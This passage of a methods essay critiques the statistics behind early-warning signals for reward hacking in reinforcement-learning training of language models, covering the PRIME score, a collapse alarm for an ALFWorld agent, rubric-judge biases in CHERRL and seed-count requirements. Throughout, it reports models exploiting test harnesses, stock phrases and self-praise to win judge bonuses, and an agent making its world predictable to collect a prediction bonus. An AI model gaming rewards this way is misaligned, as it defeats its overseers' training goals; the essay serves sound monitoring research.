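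The PRIME score stayed near 0.73 throughout the gold training, when the model hardly hacked. This fits the interpretation that the score measures an ability the model retains, which would also explain the quick relapse. But it is a problem for an alarm, because the warning would continue after an operator repaired the reward. A higher score also did not always mean more hacking when models were compared. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest final score, 0.82, but a hack rate of 48%, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time.

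The last experiment tests whether PRIME plays a causal role in hacking. Beigi and colleagues identified a direction in the model's activations for each of the three components and subtracted the part of the activations that lay along it. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions or directions associated with coding success. Coding accuracy outside the test harness barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59, while removing the coding-success direction lowered it to 0.44. Ordinary failures increased, and Beigi and colleagues present the result as evidence that PRIME contributes to hacking, not as a remedy. The experiment provides no information about the length of the lead, because an ability that is necessary for hacking can appear 10 steps before it in one run and 100 in another.

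## Early-warning claims that rest on three to six runs

The PRIME study's 40-step lead comes from averaged curves, but some studies report each run separately. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, fixed an alarm rule in advance and tested it on three training runs that later collapsed. The alarm came 73, 53 and 13 steps before the collapse. Few studies in this field test a signal so carefully, but three successes out of three are compatible with an alarm that precedes collapse in only 29% of runs.

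### An agent that makes its world predictable

Wang trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks and has at most 50 actions per episode. Because success is rare early in training, Wang used a common remedy and gave the agent a small bonus for predicting what it would see next. A program scores each prediction between 0 and 1 against the real observation, and the bonus is 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous action. These changes mostly cancel over an episode. The total bonus can't exceed 0.1, whereas completing the task earns 10.

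The bonus looks too small to do harm, but GRPO rescales it. The standard version of the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, the prediction bonus can be almost the only thing that differs between them. If attempt *i* earns a bonus of λ*s*ᵢ, its scaled advantage is

(λ*s*ᵢ − λ*s̄*) / (λσ) = (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / σ,

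where *s̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the *s* values in the group. The factor λ cancels. Bonuses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and bonuses a tenth of that size give exactly the same advantages (own calculation). In Wang's runs with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages in all-fail groups reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three runs collapsed.

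An agent can predict its observations most easily if nothing new happens. Collapsed models predicted their observations perfectly but completed no tasks. In a replay, a collapsed model visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and its rate of repeating the same action rose from 21% to 93%.

Removing only the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The 4-billion-parameter model then finished at 51.6% success, compared with 1.0% with the division in place and 49.5% for a model trained without the bonus.

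### A rule fixed before the test

The alarm requires three changes during a run: the entropy of the model's outputs (a measure of their variety) must decline, prediction accuracy must reach 0.95, and the average episode must reach 47.5 actions, which is 95% of the maximum length. The changes don't have to happen at the same step, since they tend to come one after another. Falling entropy alone would be a poor alarm, because in one healthy run entropy dropped to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

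Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, froze the rule, and applied it once to fourteen other runs. Three of these had collapsed, and the alarm came 73 steps before the collapse in the run with groups of eight attempts, 53 steps before in the run with λ at 0.01, and 13 steps before in the run with groups of sixteen. Wang didn't adjust the thresholds to fit these runs, so tuning can't have inflated the leads.

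The other eleven runs stayed healthy, and the alarm went off in one of them. That run ended training level with the baseline but scored only 38.6% on a larger test afterwards, so the alarm may have detected a real weakness. Wang discloses that two of the eleven runs had influenced the design of the rule, which leaves one alarm in nine independent healthy runs.

The healthy runs make the test much more informative, because an alarm set to go off at a fixed time would have gone off in all of them. Four alarms assigned at random among the fourteen runs would include all three collapses only about 1% of the time (own calculation), so the rule clearly separates collapsing runs from healthy ones.

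It is less clear how much of this is forecasting. Perfect predictions and full-length episodes are features of the collapsed state, so the alarm was bound to go off in these runs eventually. The length condition may also detect failures that are already visible. If an episode ends when the agent completes its task, and successful episodes take 25 actions on average, an overall average of 47.5 means at most 10% of episodes succeed (own calculation). An alarm on the success rate would be a natural baseline, but Wang compares the rule only with an alarm on entropy alone.

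### Three out of three

Suppose the alarm comes first in a share *p* of collapsing runs. It will then come first in three independent runs out of three with probability *p*³. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses this probability to find the values of *p* that the result doesn't rule out. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the value at which a result this good would occur 2.5% of the time:

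*p*³ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.29.

Three out of three is compatible with any reliability from 29% to 100% (own calculation). The upper limit is 100% because a perfect alarm would always produce this result.

When a result includes both successes and failures, the interval has a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low has that same probability. For one false alarm in eleven healthy runs, the interval for the false alarm rate is 0.2% to 41%. With only the nine independent runs, the upper limit rises to 48% (own calculations).

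This interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. To guarantee this, it is wider than necessary in most cases. The Wilson interval, which suited the 50 successes out of 50 described earlier, starts at 44% for three out of three. But an alarm with a reliability of 43% would score three out of three 8% of the time, and the Wilson interval would then always miss the true value (own calculations).

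The calculation also assumes three runs of one recipe, but Wang's three runs each used a different recipe, all with seed 0. The 29% therefore applies to a loosely defined family of similar recipes, which were chosen to study group size and λ rather than drawn at random. Each recipe has only one run, a success, so the exact interval for any one recipe starts at 2.5% (own calculation).

Five more runs collapsed after the date of the test, but Wang never scored the alarm on them, although the expensive part, training the models, is already done. One repeated a recipe from the calibration set with a new seed, which is the kind of run that would help most. Another, on a simulated shopping task, had almost no successes from the start, so no alarm could have come early enough to be useful. If the alarm came before the collapse in the other four, the record would be seven out of seven and the lower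 limit would rise to 59% (own calculation).

The rule would not flag some collapses. In another experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to predict observations through an extra training objective instead of a bonus. Two of three seeds collapsed, while the other reached 85% success, the best result of any run that trained on correct predictions. Episodes in this type of collapse don't run to full length, so the rule's third condition isn't met. Wang treats these runs as outside the rule's scope, which is reasonable for a rule designed around the bonus. Someone who wants a warning of any collapse would count them as misses, so the rule would have caught three of five collapses, with an interval from 15% to 95% (own calculation).

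### A bootstrap interval that cannot reach zero

The three leads average 46 steps, with a standard deviation of 31 and a standard error of 31/√3, or about 18 steps. With three values, the t interval extends 4.30 standard errors to either side of the mean, from −30 to 122 steps (own calculation). The interval includes zero even though every lead was positive, because three values provide very little information about how much leads vary.

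The percentile bootstrap gives a 95% interval of 13 to 73 steps for the mean lead. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three leads with replacement from 73, 53 and 13. One of them is 13 three times and another is 73 three times, each with a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at each end, so the interval is the full range of the data. A 99% interval would be the same (own calculations).

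The bootstrap interval can't extend below the shortest observed lead, because an average of resampled leads can't be lower than that. So if all the observed leads are positive, the interval excludes zero, even if there are only two runs or one of the leads is a single step.

With three runs, a bootstrap interval can easily exclude zero by chance. If a signal is equally likely to come before or after the onset, all three leads will be positive in one study out of eight (12.5%, own calculation), and the bootstrap interval will lie entirely above zero in every one of those studies. When the true average lead is zero, a well-calibrated 95% interval should lie entirely above zero only 2.5% of the time.

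The range from 13 to 73 steps can be read as a 75% confidence interval for the median lead (own calculation), because three runs of one recipe all fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time. The earlier coverage table gives 75% for three runs of a single task for the same reason.

The t interval still assumes a bell curve, and neither interval accounts for a rare late alarm that did not occur in the three runs.

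### Ahead of which collapse?

Wang uses three definitions of when a run collapses. The first is the "turn", when the success rate begins its steady decline. The second is the first test in a lasting stretch with success of 6.5% or less (at most two successes in 32 episodes). The third is the first test with no successes. The leads of 73, 53 and 13 steps use the second definition. In the run with groups of eight, that point came at step 130, and the first zero came at step 135.

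In the calibration run with the 4-billion-parameter model, the turn came at about step 45, forty steps before the first zero. Wang reports that the warning signs lead the turn by 15 to 30 steps, but this can't be true of the run with groups of sixteen. In that run the alarm came only 13 steps before the collapse point, and the turn came before the collapse point too, so the alarm either led the turn by less than 13 steps or came after it.

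Which definition matters depends on how late a run can still be rescued from collapse. Wang concludes that collapse is irreversible after the turn, so an alarm would have to come before then. The experiments don't quite establish this. One kept the division by the standard deviation until 70 steps after the first zero. Another shrank the bonus gradually during training, but this has little effect until the bonus is almost gone, and by then the success rate was already zero. No experiment removed the division by the standard deviation after the turn but before the first zero, so an alarm in that interval might still be useful.

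The collapse points are also slightly imprecise because Wang tested the models only every five steps. The success rate could have fallen below the limit up to five steps before a test showed it, so the shortest lead could be as little as 8 steps (own calculation).

The group-size experiments show how easily a single run per recipe can mislead. Wang predicted that larger groups would delay collapse. The first zero came at step 85 with groups of four and at step 135 with groups of eight, as predicted, but at step 80 with groups of sixteen. A second seed of the original recipe with groups of four reached zero at step 55, thirty steps earlier than the first seed (own calculation). Chance differences between runs could therefore account for much of the variation, and for the gap between a lead of 73 steps and one of 13.

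### One run per bias

The same difficulty affects comparisons between types of reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training environment with planted weaknesses. One language model judges the quality of each output, and a second judge checks for a single feature, such as a stock phrase or the answer's praise for itself. An output with the feature gets a bonus of 0.5 added to its quality score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Because the researchers record the two scores separately, they can see when the model being trained starts to sacrifice quality for the bonus.

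They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following (the VerInstruct data set) and on health questions (HealthBench), with four kinds of bias for each and one run in each of the eight settings. Six of the eight runs hacked within the training period. The window in the table runs from the earliest to the latest onset under the paper's twelve pairs of thresholds.

| Setting | Onset | Window | Odds ratio |
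|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, stock phrase | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, stock phrase | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in good and bad outputs during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good outputs. The researchers propose that a model discovers such a feature sooner because training already reinforces it along with good work. If so, a lower ratio should mean a later onset.

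The rank correlation between onset and odds ratio is −0.83, but with only six points, a random ordering would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Without the two self-praise runs, the correlation falls to −0.4 (own calculations). Lyu and colleagues found a correlation of almost the same size between exposure and onset, but over 14 onsets, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

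The researchers report no second seed for any setting, so they can't separate the effect of a bias from the effect of a seed. On HealthBench, the tone bias set in 23 steps before the stock phrase. Two runs of a single recipe with onsets around step 80 would differ by more than that, about 36 steps on average, given the 40% spread estimated from the runs of Deng and colleagues (own calculation). The late onset of self-praise is more convincing, because it appears on both data sets and comes more than 340 steps after the three earliest onsets.

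The closest thing to a repeat is a set of runs in which the researchers changed the bonus size in two of the settings.

| Bonus | HealthBench, stock phrase: odds ratio | Onset | VerInstruct, format: odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 133 | 0.88 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 91 | 0.86 | 301 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 70 | 0.95 | 262 |

The format bias took over much later at every bonus size, so the difference between these two settings is probably real. The evidence for the proposed explanation is weaker. The paper states that features with a lower odds ratio consistently took longer to discover, but with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, hacking began first in the setting with the lower ratio. If the ratio is calculated from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, this happens at all three bonus sizes.

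These six runs are not conclusive, because two settings may differ in many ways besides their odds ratios. A better test would compare many settings, with several seeds for each.

### When the onset is uncertain

The windows in the first CHERRL table are between 4 and 142 steps wide. Two of the six are wider than the 40-step lead in the PRIME study. A hypothetical signal that fires at step 130 in the VerInstruct run with the stock phrase would be 15 steps late by the definition that gives the earliest onset, and 31 steps early by the one that gives the latest (own calculation). A confidence interval for the average lead doesn't include this uncertainty, because it is calculated as if each lead were exact.

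Repeating the training wouldn't remove the problem. If hacking grows slowly in every run of a recipe, changing the threshold will shift all the onsets in the same direction. Extra runs would then help estimate the lead more precisely, but it would still depend on an arbitrary threshold.

The paper uses the most frequent of the twelve candidate onsets as its label. In all six runs, this onset falls at the start of the window or one step later. That makes it a cautious choice for measuring leads, because leads measured to it will usually be shorter than leads measured to a later point.

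Even the onset window doesn't cover every reasonable definition of onset. In a separate analysis of the VerInstruct format run in the paper, the shortcut reached a smoothed prevalence of 20% at step 171. The run's onset window starts at step 301, partly because the main definition also requires a gap between the two reward scores. A signal at step 200 would therefore come 29 steps after onset by the first measure, but at least 101 steps before it by the second.

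The choice of label also affects how detectors are evaluated. The researchers built an agent that reads a training log and estimates when hacking began. Its errors add up to 120 steps over the six runs, but 82 of those come from the format run, where its estimate of step 383 fell well inside the window. Measured from the nearest edge of each window, the total error is 11 steps. The agent sees the complete log after the run, so an estimate that falls before the reference onset is not an advance warning.

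Six runs are also few for comparing detectors. Against a general coding agent that used the same language model, the new detector was closer to the reference onset in four runs, equally close in one and farther away in one. If the two were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur 38% of the time (own calculation). The researchers reran the detectors on four of the logs, which measures how consistent each detector is, but not how well it would do on a new training run.

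### Sixteen predictions from two models

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested an early indicator of hacking, but on models trained on worked examples instead of with reinforcement learning. The method estimates the hack rate while hacks are still rare. It starts the model's reasoning with text that leads towards a hack, then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. The estimates were far too low early in training, but EleutherAI reports that their trend perfectly separated the six cases in which the hack rate later passed 10% from the ten in which it didn't.

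All six positive cases come from one model trained on exploits. The counts fit eight types of exploit in each of two models, although EleutherAI also describes a third model. If so, eight of the ten negative cases come from a model trained on unrelated data, and a score could classify those correctly just by telling the two models apart. EleutherAI cautions that only two negative cases come from the exploit-trained model. Random scores would rank the six positive cases above those two once in 28 attempts (own calculation), even ignoring that all eight share a single training run.

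## How many seeds a claim of early warning needs

The tests in this section count a run with reward hacking as a success if the signal fires before the hacking starts and as a miss if it doesn't. Showing that a signal does better than a coin toss takes at least five such runs, all of them successes. Showing that the signal is reliable takes more runs, and the number rises steeply with the reliability claimed.

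### Better than a coin toss

The sign test uses only whether each lead is positive. If a signal were equally likely to come before or after onset, it would come first in all of *n* runs with probability 1/2ⁿ. That is 6.3% for four runs and 3.1% for five, so reaching the 5% level takes at least five runs, with the signal first in all five.

This test is one-sided, meaning that it tests only whether the signal comes early. Researchers who would also have reported a signal that always came late need the two-sided test, which doubles the probability for five runs to 6.3% and so raises the minimum to six out of six runs. If the signal fails to come early in one run, the one-sided minimum rises to seven out of eight (own calculations).

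The sign test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of leads, which is useful when onset times may be skewed. But it counts a lead of one step as much as a lead of a hundred. If researchers evaluate the model only every ten steps, the signal and the onset can fall on the same step and produce a tie. The textbook sign test discards ties, but an alarm that comes at the same time as the hacking gives no advance warning, so a tie should count as a miss.

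With only the minimum number of runs, even a good signal has a considerable chance of failing the test. If a signal truly comes first in 80% of runs, a study needs about 16 runs to give it an 80% chance of passing, and the signal must come first in at least 12 of them to pass (own calculation).

### More reliable than 80, 90 or 95%

To claim that a signal comes first in more than 90% of runs, researchers need a result that would be unlikely if the true figure were 90% or lower. A signal with a reliability of exactly 90% succeeds in all *n* runs with probability 0.9ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most 5% gives

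*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4,

or 29 runs without a miss. This is the reasoning behind the exact binomial interval, except that the full 5% goes to the lower limit, because the claim has no upper limit to get wrong.

If the signal misses once, the calculation must also include the probability of exactly one miss, and the number of runs needed rises to 46. The table gives the minimum number of runs for other claims and the compute for the version that needs the least. The compute figures assume about 49 A100 GPU-hours per run for the 4B model in the SimHack data and 13 for the 0.6B model (own calculations).

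| Claimed reliability | Runs with no miss | Runs with one miss | Runs with two misses | GPU-hours with no miss, 4B | GPU-hours with no miss, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 | 250 | 65 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 690 | 180 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 1,400 | 380 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 2,900 | 770 |

If the signal precedes reward hacking in five out of five training runs, that supports a claim that it is more than 55% reliable, and ten out of ten supports a claim of more than 74% (own calculations).

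A claim needs at least this many runs, and even then a good signal can easily fail the test. A signal that truly comes first in 95% of runs has only a 23% chance of coming first in all of 29 runs (own calculation). A study planned around 29 runs would therefore probably fail to show that this signal comes first in more than 90% of runs, although it does.

A variant of the earlier power formula, for one proportion instead of two averages, gives the number of runs for a fair chance. If *p*₀ is the reliability to exceed and *p*₁ the true reliability, then

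*n* = [(z_α √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + z_β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

For a one-sided test, z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.84. With *p*₀ at 0.90 and *p*₁ at 0.95, the test needs about 180 runs and allows about 11 misses. For the 4B model, these runs would take roughly 9,000 GPU-hours, as many as Deng and colleagues used for all 325 of their runs (own calculations).

The test needs so many runs because a true reliability of 95% is close to the 90% threshold. A signal that comes first in 99% of runs is much easier to confirm. It would have a 92% chance of passing a test that allows at most one miss in 46 runs (own calculation). Researchers who expect a reliability of about 95% might do better to claim "above 80%", which they have a realistic chance of showing.

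### Runs that never hack

Runs without an onset don't count toward these totals. In the *hacktrace* example, hacking occurred in seven of ten seeds. At that rate, getting 29 runs with hacking would take about 42 runs on average, or about 47 for a 90% chance of success (own calculations). A setting can also produce no onsets at all, as happened in two of the eight settings in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, possibly because the rewarded feature was so rare that the model would have needed many more steps to discover it.

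Runs that never hack help measure false alarms. If 13 of 42 runs never hack and the signal fires in none of those 13, the false alarm rate is below 21% with 95% confidence (own calculation). This estimate requires the runs without hacking to last as long as the others, because a run that ends at step 100 is weak evidence about an alarm that usually fires at step 150.

Stopping each hacking run once the onset is certain saves some compute, because its lead is then known. The runs can also go in parallel. Each run in the SimHack data used four GPUs, and a 4B run took about 12 hours. A single machine with four GPUs would need about 15 days to do 29 such runs one after another and three months for 180 (own calculations).

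### A clock also comes first

A coin toss is a weak baseline because reward hacking usually begins partway through a run. An alarm set for a fixed step can therefore precede the hacking every time, and so can any quantity that rises steadily during training, if its threshold is low enough.

Seismologists have had the same problem with earthquake predictions. In *Testing earthquake predictions*, Luen and Stark (2008) tried a simple rule that, after any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or greater, predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. On a world catalogue for 2000 to 2004, the rule predicted about 5% of earthquakes and beat chance with a p-value below 0.001. It succeeded only because earthquakes cluster in time, and the test simulated chance by shuffling the earthquakes' times, which removed the clustering. Luen and Stark therefore recommend comparing a proposed method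 with a simple rule on the same earthquakes. They also point out that a method can predict every earthquake and still be worthless if its alarm covers the entire region and period.

Studies of epileptic seizure prediction control for how long an alarm is on. According to *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction*, a random alarm that is on for a share ρ of the time catches each seizure with probability ρ, so it catches *n* out of *n* with probability ρⁿ. *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* requires a forecasting method to do significantly better than a random alarm with the same total time in warning. The coin toss is equivalent to a random alarm that is on half the time. If a precursor signal is above its threshold for 70% of the steps in a run, a random alarm that is on equally often has a 17% chance of catching five onsets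 out of five (own calculation).

Even this comparison is too easy for a signal that rises during training, because the signal and the hacking both tend to come later in a run, while the random alarm is as likely to be on at the start as at the end. The fixed-step alarm is a harder baseline to beat.

The table shows five invented runs with the same leads as earlier, which were 9, 31, 38, 52 and 90 steps. The signal fired at steps 112, 102, 112, 116 and 113, for an average of 111. The clock is an alarm that goes off at step 111 in every run, and the last column is an alarm that goes off when the hack rate reaches 5%.

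| Onset | Lead of the signal | Lead of the clock | Lead of the 5% hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| 133 | 31 | 22 | 18 |
| 150 | 38 | 39 | 19 |
| 168 | 52 | 57 | 19 |
| 203 | 90 | 92 | 27 |
| Average | 44 | 44 | 19 |

The signal came first in all five runs, with an average lead of 44 steps. The clock did exactly as well without measuring anything, and its lead was longer in four of the five runs. The signal fires at nearly the same step every time, so it contains almost no information about which runs will hack early. An operator who needs ten steps of warning would get them from either the clock or the hack rate in all five runs, but from the signal in only four.

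The variance of the lead shows what a signal must do to beat the clock. The clock's step never changes, so its lead varies exactly as much as the onset does. A signal's lead varies less than this only if

Var(*S*) < 2 Cov(*O*, *S*).

If a signal and the onset of reward hacking are equally variable, their correlation has to be above 0.5 for the signal to precede onset more often than an alarm fixed at the signal's average step. Under the earlier assumption that onset in the PRIME study has a standard deviation of 66 steps around step 164, an alarm fixed at step 124 would come first in 73% of runs without any measurement. An equally variable signal that also fires at step 124 on average, but independently of the onset, would come first in only 67% (own calculations).

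The clock's step must be fixed in advance. It could be the average step at which the signal appeared in earlier runs, or the 20th percentile of onset, which Deng and colleagues estimate before training. If that estimate is right, a clock set just before the 20th percentile precedes onset in 80% of runs, so a signal that is 80% reliable should have to show a longer typical lead or fewer false alarms than the clock.

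### The hack rate at a lower threshold

When hacking grows slowly, the hack rate alone can give a long warning. In the CHERRL run that rewarded a particular output format on instruction-following tasks, the hack rate took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. An alarm at 20% would therefore precede an onset defined at 30% by about 140 steps. In the other five runs, the hack rate rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset, so an alarm set below the onset threshold would probably have given less warning.

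Researchers can measure this baseline, the hack rate, only if they already know what the hack looks like. A signal that works for unknown hacks could therefore be valuable even if it did no better than the hack rate in tests with a known hack. It would still have to predict hacking better than elapsed training time, which researchers can also measure without knowing the hack.

Both comparisons should use the same runs, since a late onset of hacking gives every alarm more time to fire first. Only runs in which one alarm succeeds and the other misses can show which leads more reliably. If both fire before onset in all five runs, the study contains no evidence that either is more reliable. Suppose the signal precedes onset in 95% of runs and the clock in 80%, and their misses are unrelated. They will then disagree in about 23% of runs, and a study will need about 60 hacking runs to have 80%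 power to show that the signal is more reliable (own calculations).

Lead lengths contain more information than successes and misses, but one or two runs can dominate them. CHERRL tested a general coding agent with four language models on six training logs. The agent's onset estimates were off by totals of 198, 269, 274 and 420 steps. For each of the two least accurate versions, a single run accounts for more than half the total. Without those two runs, these versions become the two most accurate (own calculation).

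### Twenty signals and five runs

The calculations so far assume a single signal, chosen before anyone looked at the runs, but a training log contains dozens of candidates, such as output length, entropy, reward variance and many measurements from inside the network.

A useless signal has a 1 in 32 chance of five leads in five runs, so with 20 independent ones the chance that at least one succeeds is

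1 − (31/32)²⁰ = 0.47.

A team that tests 20 useless signals will thus find a "perfect" one almost half the time (own calculation).

One remedy for testing many signals is the Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend. It divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so with 20 signals, each has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. Showing that a signal is better than a coin toss then takes nine runs without a miss, and showing that it is more than 90% reliable takes 57 instead of 29 (own calculations). The correction has to include the signals that the team tried and dropped, which readers can't count unless the paper lists them.

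Signals from the same runs tend to rise and fall together, so testing 20 of them gives fewer than 20 independent chances of a false positive, and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) uses a step-down procedure that accounts for such correlations when comparing reinforcement learning agents. It compares the largest observed difference with the largest differences that appear when scores are shuffled between agents. If the difference is significant, the procedure removes that comparison and repeats the test on the rest.

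Choosing a threshold is also a search, and five runs provide almost no protection against it. In each run, the signal comes first at any threshold up to its peak before onset. The lowest of the five peaks is therefore a threshold at which the signal comes first in all five runs. In a sixth run of the same recipe, there is a one in six chance that the signal's peak before onset will be below that threshold, in which case the signal will not come first.

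If researchers choose the threshold after seeing the results, any continuous quantity can cross it before reward hacking begins in all five runs, even if the two are unrelated. The quantity will then come first in about 83% of new runs on average (own calculation). For a step counter, the chosen threshold would be a step just before the earliest of the five onsets. With 19 tuning runs instead of five, the average would rise to 95%.

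### Testing on new seeds

A simpler remedy is to choose the signal, its threshold and the definition of onset on one set of runs, write them down, and then test them on new seeds. The original counts apply without correction because the new runs did not influence those choices. Wang used this procedure for the collapse alarm, with four runs for calibration and fourteen for the test.

For the weakest claim, searching on five runs and testing on five new ones takes ten runs, compared with nine under the Bonferroni correction for 20 signals. For reliability above 90%, searching on five runs and testing on 29 new ones takes 34, compared with 57 (own calculations). Testing on new seeds also accounts for choices that are hard to count, such as how to smooth the signal, although a search on only five runs may pick the wrong signal.

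In algorithm tuning, settings chosen using one random seed can do badly on new seeds. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) isolated this effect by tuning a solver for logic problems on a single problem, so that only the seeds differed between tuning and testing. When the tuning method judged each setting by one seed, it quickly found settings that did extremely well on that seed, but the advantage didn't carry over to others.

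Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found the same problem in reinforcement learning. They tuned the settings of PPO, a common training algorithm, on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm in which lower scores are better. With one tuning seed, one tuning tool reached an average of 71, but its settings averaged 341 on new seeds. With three tuning seeds, it averaged 76 on those seeds and 381 on new ones, while random search averaged 88 and 99. More tuning seeds helped in some cases and not in others, and only testing on separate seeds showed which. They recommend that papers report which seeds were used for tuning and which for testing.

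Detectors of reward hacking can have a similar problem. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a detector from three training seeds and found that it behaved differently on seven new ones.

The test runs also need new prompt orders if the claim is meant to hold for any order. Runs branched from an old run don't count as new seeds.

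### Adding seeds until the result is significant

If a signal comes first in four runs out of five, training more seeds will usually give better evidence, but letting the results decide when to stop raises the false positive rate. If researchers apply the sign test after every run from the fifth to the twentieth and stop as soon as it is significant, a useless signal will pass about 10% of the time, although each test on its own has an error rate below 5%. With no limit on the number of runs, a useless signal would eventually pass for certain (own calculations).

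A team can make the same mistake with the table of runs and misses. For example, it plans 29 runs to show reliability above 90%, sees one miss, and continues to 46 because the table allows one miss there. If the true reliability is exactly 90%, a team following this procedure has a 7% chance of making the false claim. Extending again to 61 runs after a second miss raises that chance to 9% (own calculations).

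Planning the extension in advance solves this. Researchers could decide to claim reliability above 90% if the first 36 runs contain no misses, or otherwise if 48 runs contain exactly one miss. This plan has a total error rate of 4.8%. It requires seven more runs than the unplanned version at the first check and two more at the second (own calculations).

*AdaStop* gives a general method of this kind for comparing agents' scores. Researchers train a batch of runs for each agent, test for a difference, and train another batch if the result is unclear, up to a maximum fixed at the start. The method divides the permitted error equally among the planned tests. In one example with a maximum of 30 runs per agent, five runs each were enough to distinguish the algorithms SAC and PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot. On Hopper, another simulated robot, 30 runs each were not enough. Mathieu and colleagues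 describe the Hopper result as equal performance, but it would be safer to call it undecided.

Such adaptive designs could improve on common practice. Mathieu and colleagues looked at 18 papers from a 2022 machine learning conference that used this family of robot tasks, and found that 11 had only three to five runs and 3 had more than ten. But they warn that the method can give wrong results if the batches are too small, and advise setting the maximum at 30 or more runs per agent. The method also compares two sets of scores, so it would have to be changed to test a claim about how reliably a signal precedes reward hacking.

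Stopping early because a signal has failed can't produce a false claim of early warning, and it usually takes only a few runs to reject a bad signal. Under a plan that requires 29 runs without a miss, a signal with a reliability of 70% takes 3.3 runs on average to miss for the first time (own calculation). Training the runs a few at a time is therefore better than starting all 29 at once, unless time matters more than compute.

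### More seeds or more recipes

Twenty-nine successes with one recipe support a claim about that recipe, but provide little evidence about a different model, learning rate or task.

If the claim is about a family of recipes, runs of the same recipe provide partly redundant evidence, so the design effect formula used for the PRIME checkpoints applies. Suppose any two runs of the same recipe have a correlation of 0.3 in whether the signal comes first. The table shows how many independent runs would estimate average reliability across the family as precisely as a total of 30 such runs (own calculations).

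| Recipes × seeds | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|
| 1 × 30 | 3 |
| 3 × 10 | 8 |
| 10 × 3 | 19 |
| 30 × 1 | 30 |

Thirty recipes with one seed each give the best estimate of the average. But if the signal misses in one recipe, nobody can tell whether the signal fails in that recipe or the run was unlucky. Using two or three seeds per recipe can roughly separate these explanations, but it makes the estimate of the average somewhat less precise. The calculation also treats the recipes as a random sample of the family, although researchers normally choose them for convenience.

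Research on hyperparameter tuning suggests that adding seeds is a poor substitute for testing in a variety of environments. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares algorithms on six environments and tests whether choosing their settings on only some of these would save compute. With two randomly chosen environments, the conclusions varied a great deal even with 100 seeds per setting, and more with three seeds. With four environments, the extra seeds needed used up all the compute saved.

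Researchers can sensibly start with a few seeds in each of several training recipes, which quickly exposes a signal that works in only one. If the signal passes this check, they can do the 29 or more runs in the recipe where they intend to use it.

The first stage may not require any new training. The SimHack data for the `run_tests()` environment include 110 runs of 11 recipes with the 4B model and 195 runs of 20 recipes with the 0.6B model. Deng and colleagues recorded every output with its reward and label at each step, and they plan to release the data. Anyone could then use hundreds of runs to compare a signal based on the text or the rewards with training time and the hack rate as predictors. Testing a signal based on the network's activations would also require the model's weights at each step, which Deng and colleagues do not mention saving.

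## Which interval to put on a lead time

A handful of leads can produce several different intervals, and the choice between them can change the conclusion. The table shows an invented data set of ten runs of one recipe, each 400 steps long. Hacking began in eight of them. In run 9 the signal fired but hacking never reached the onset threshold, and in run 10 neither event happened. (All figures derived from these ten runs are own calculations.)

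| Run | Signal | Onset | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 118 | 22 |
| 2 | 148 | 143 | −5 |
| 3 | 131 | 164 | 33 |
| 4 | 120 | 184 | 64 |
| 5 | 152 | 190 | 38 |
| 6 | 162 | 205 | 43 |
| 7 | 161 | 237 | 76 |
| 8 | 117 | 302 | 185 |
| 9 | 210 | none | |
| 10 | none | none | |

### How often the signal came first

The signal came first in seven of the eight runs with reward hacking, or 87.5%. The exact interval for its reliability is 47% to 99.7%, and the Wilson interval is 53% to 98%.

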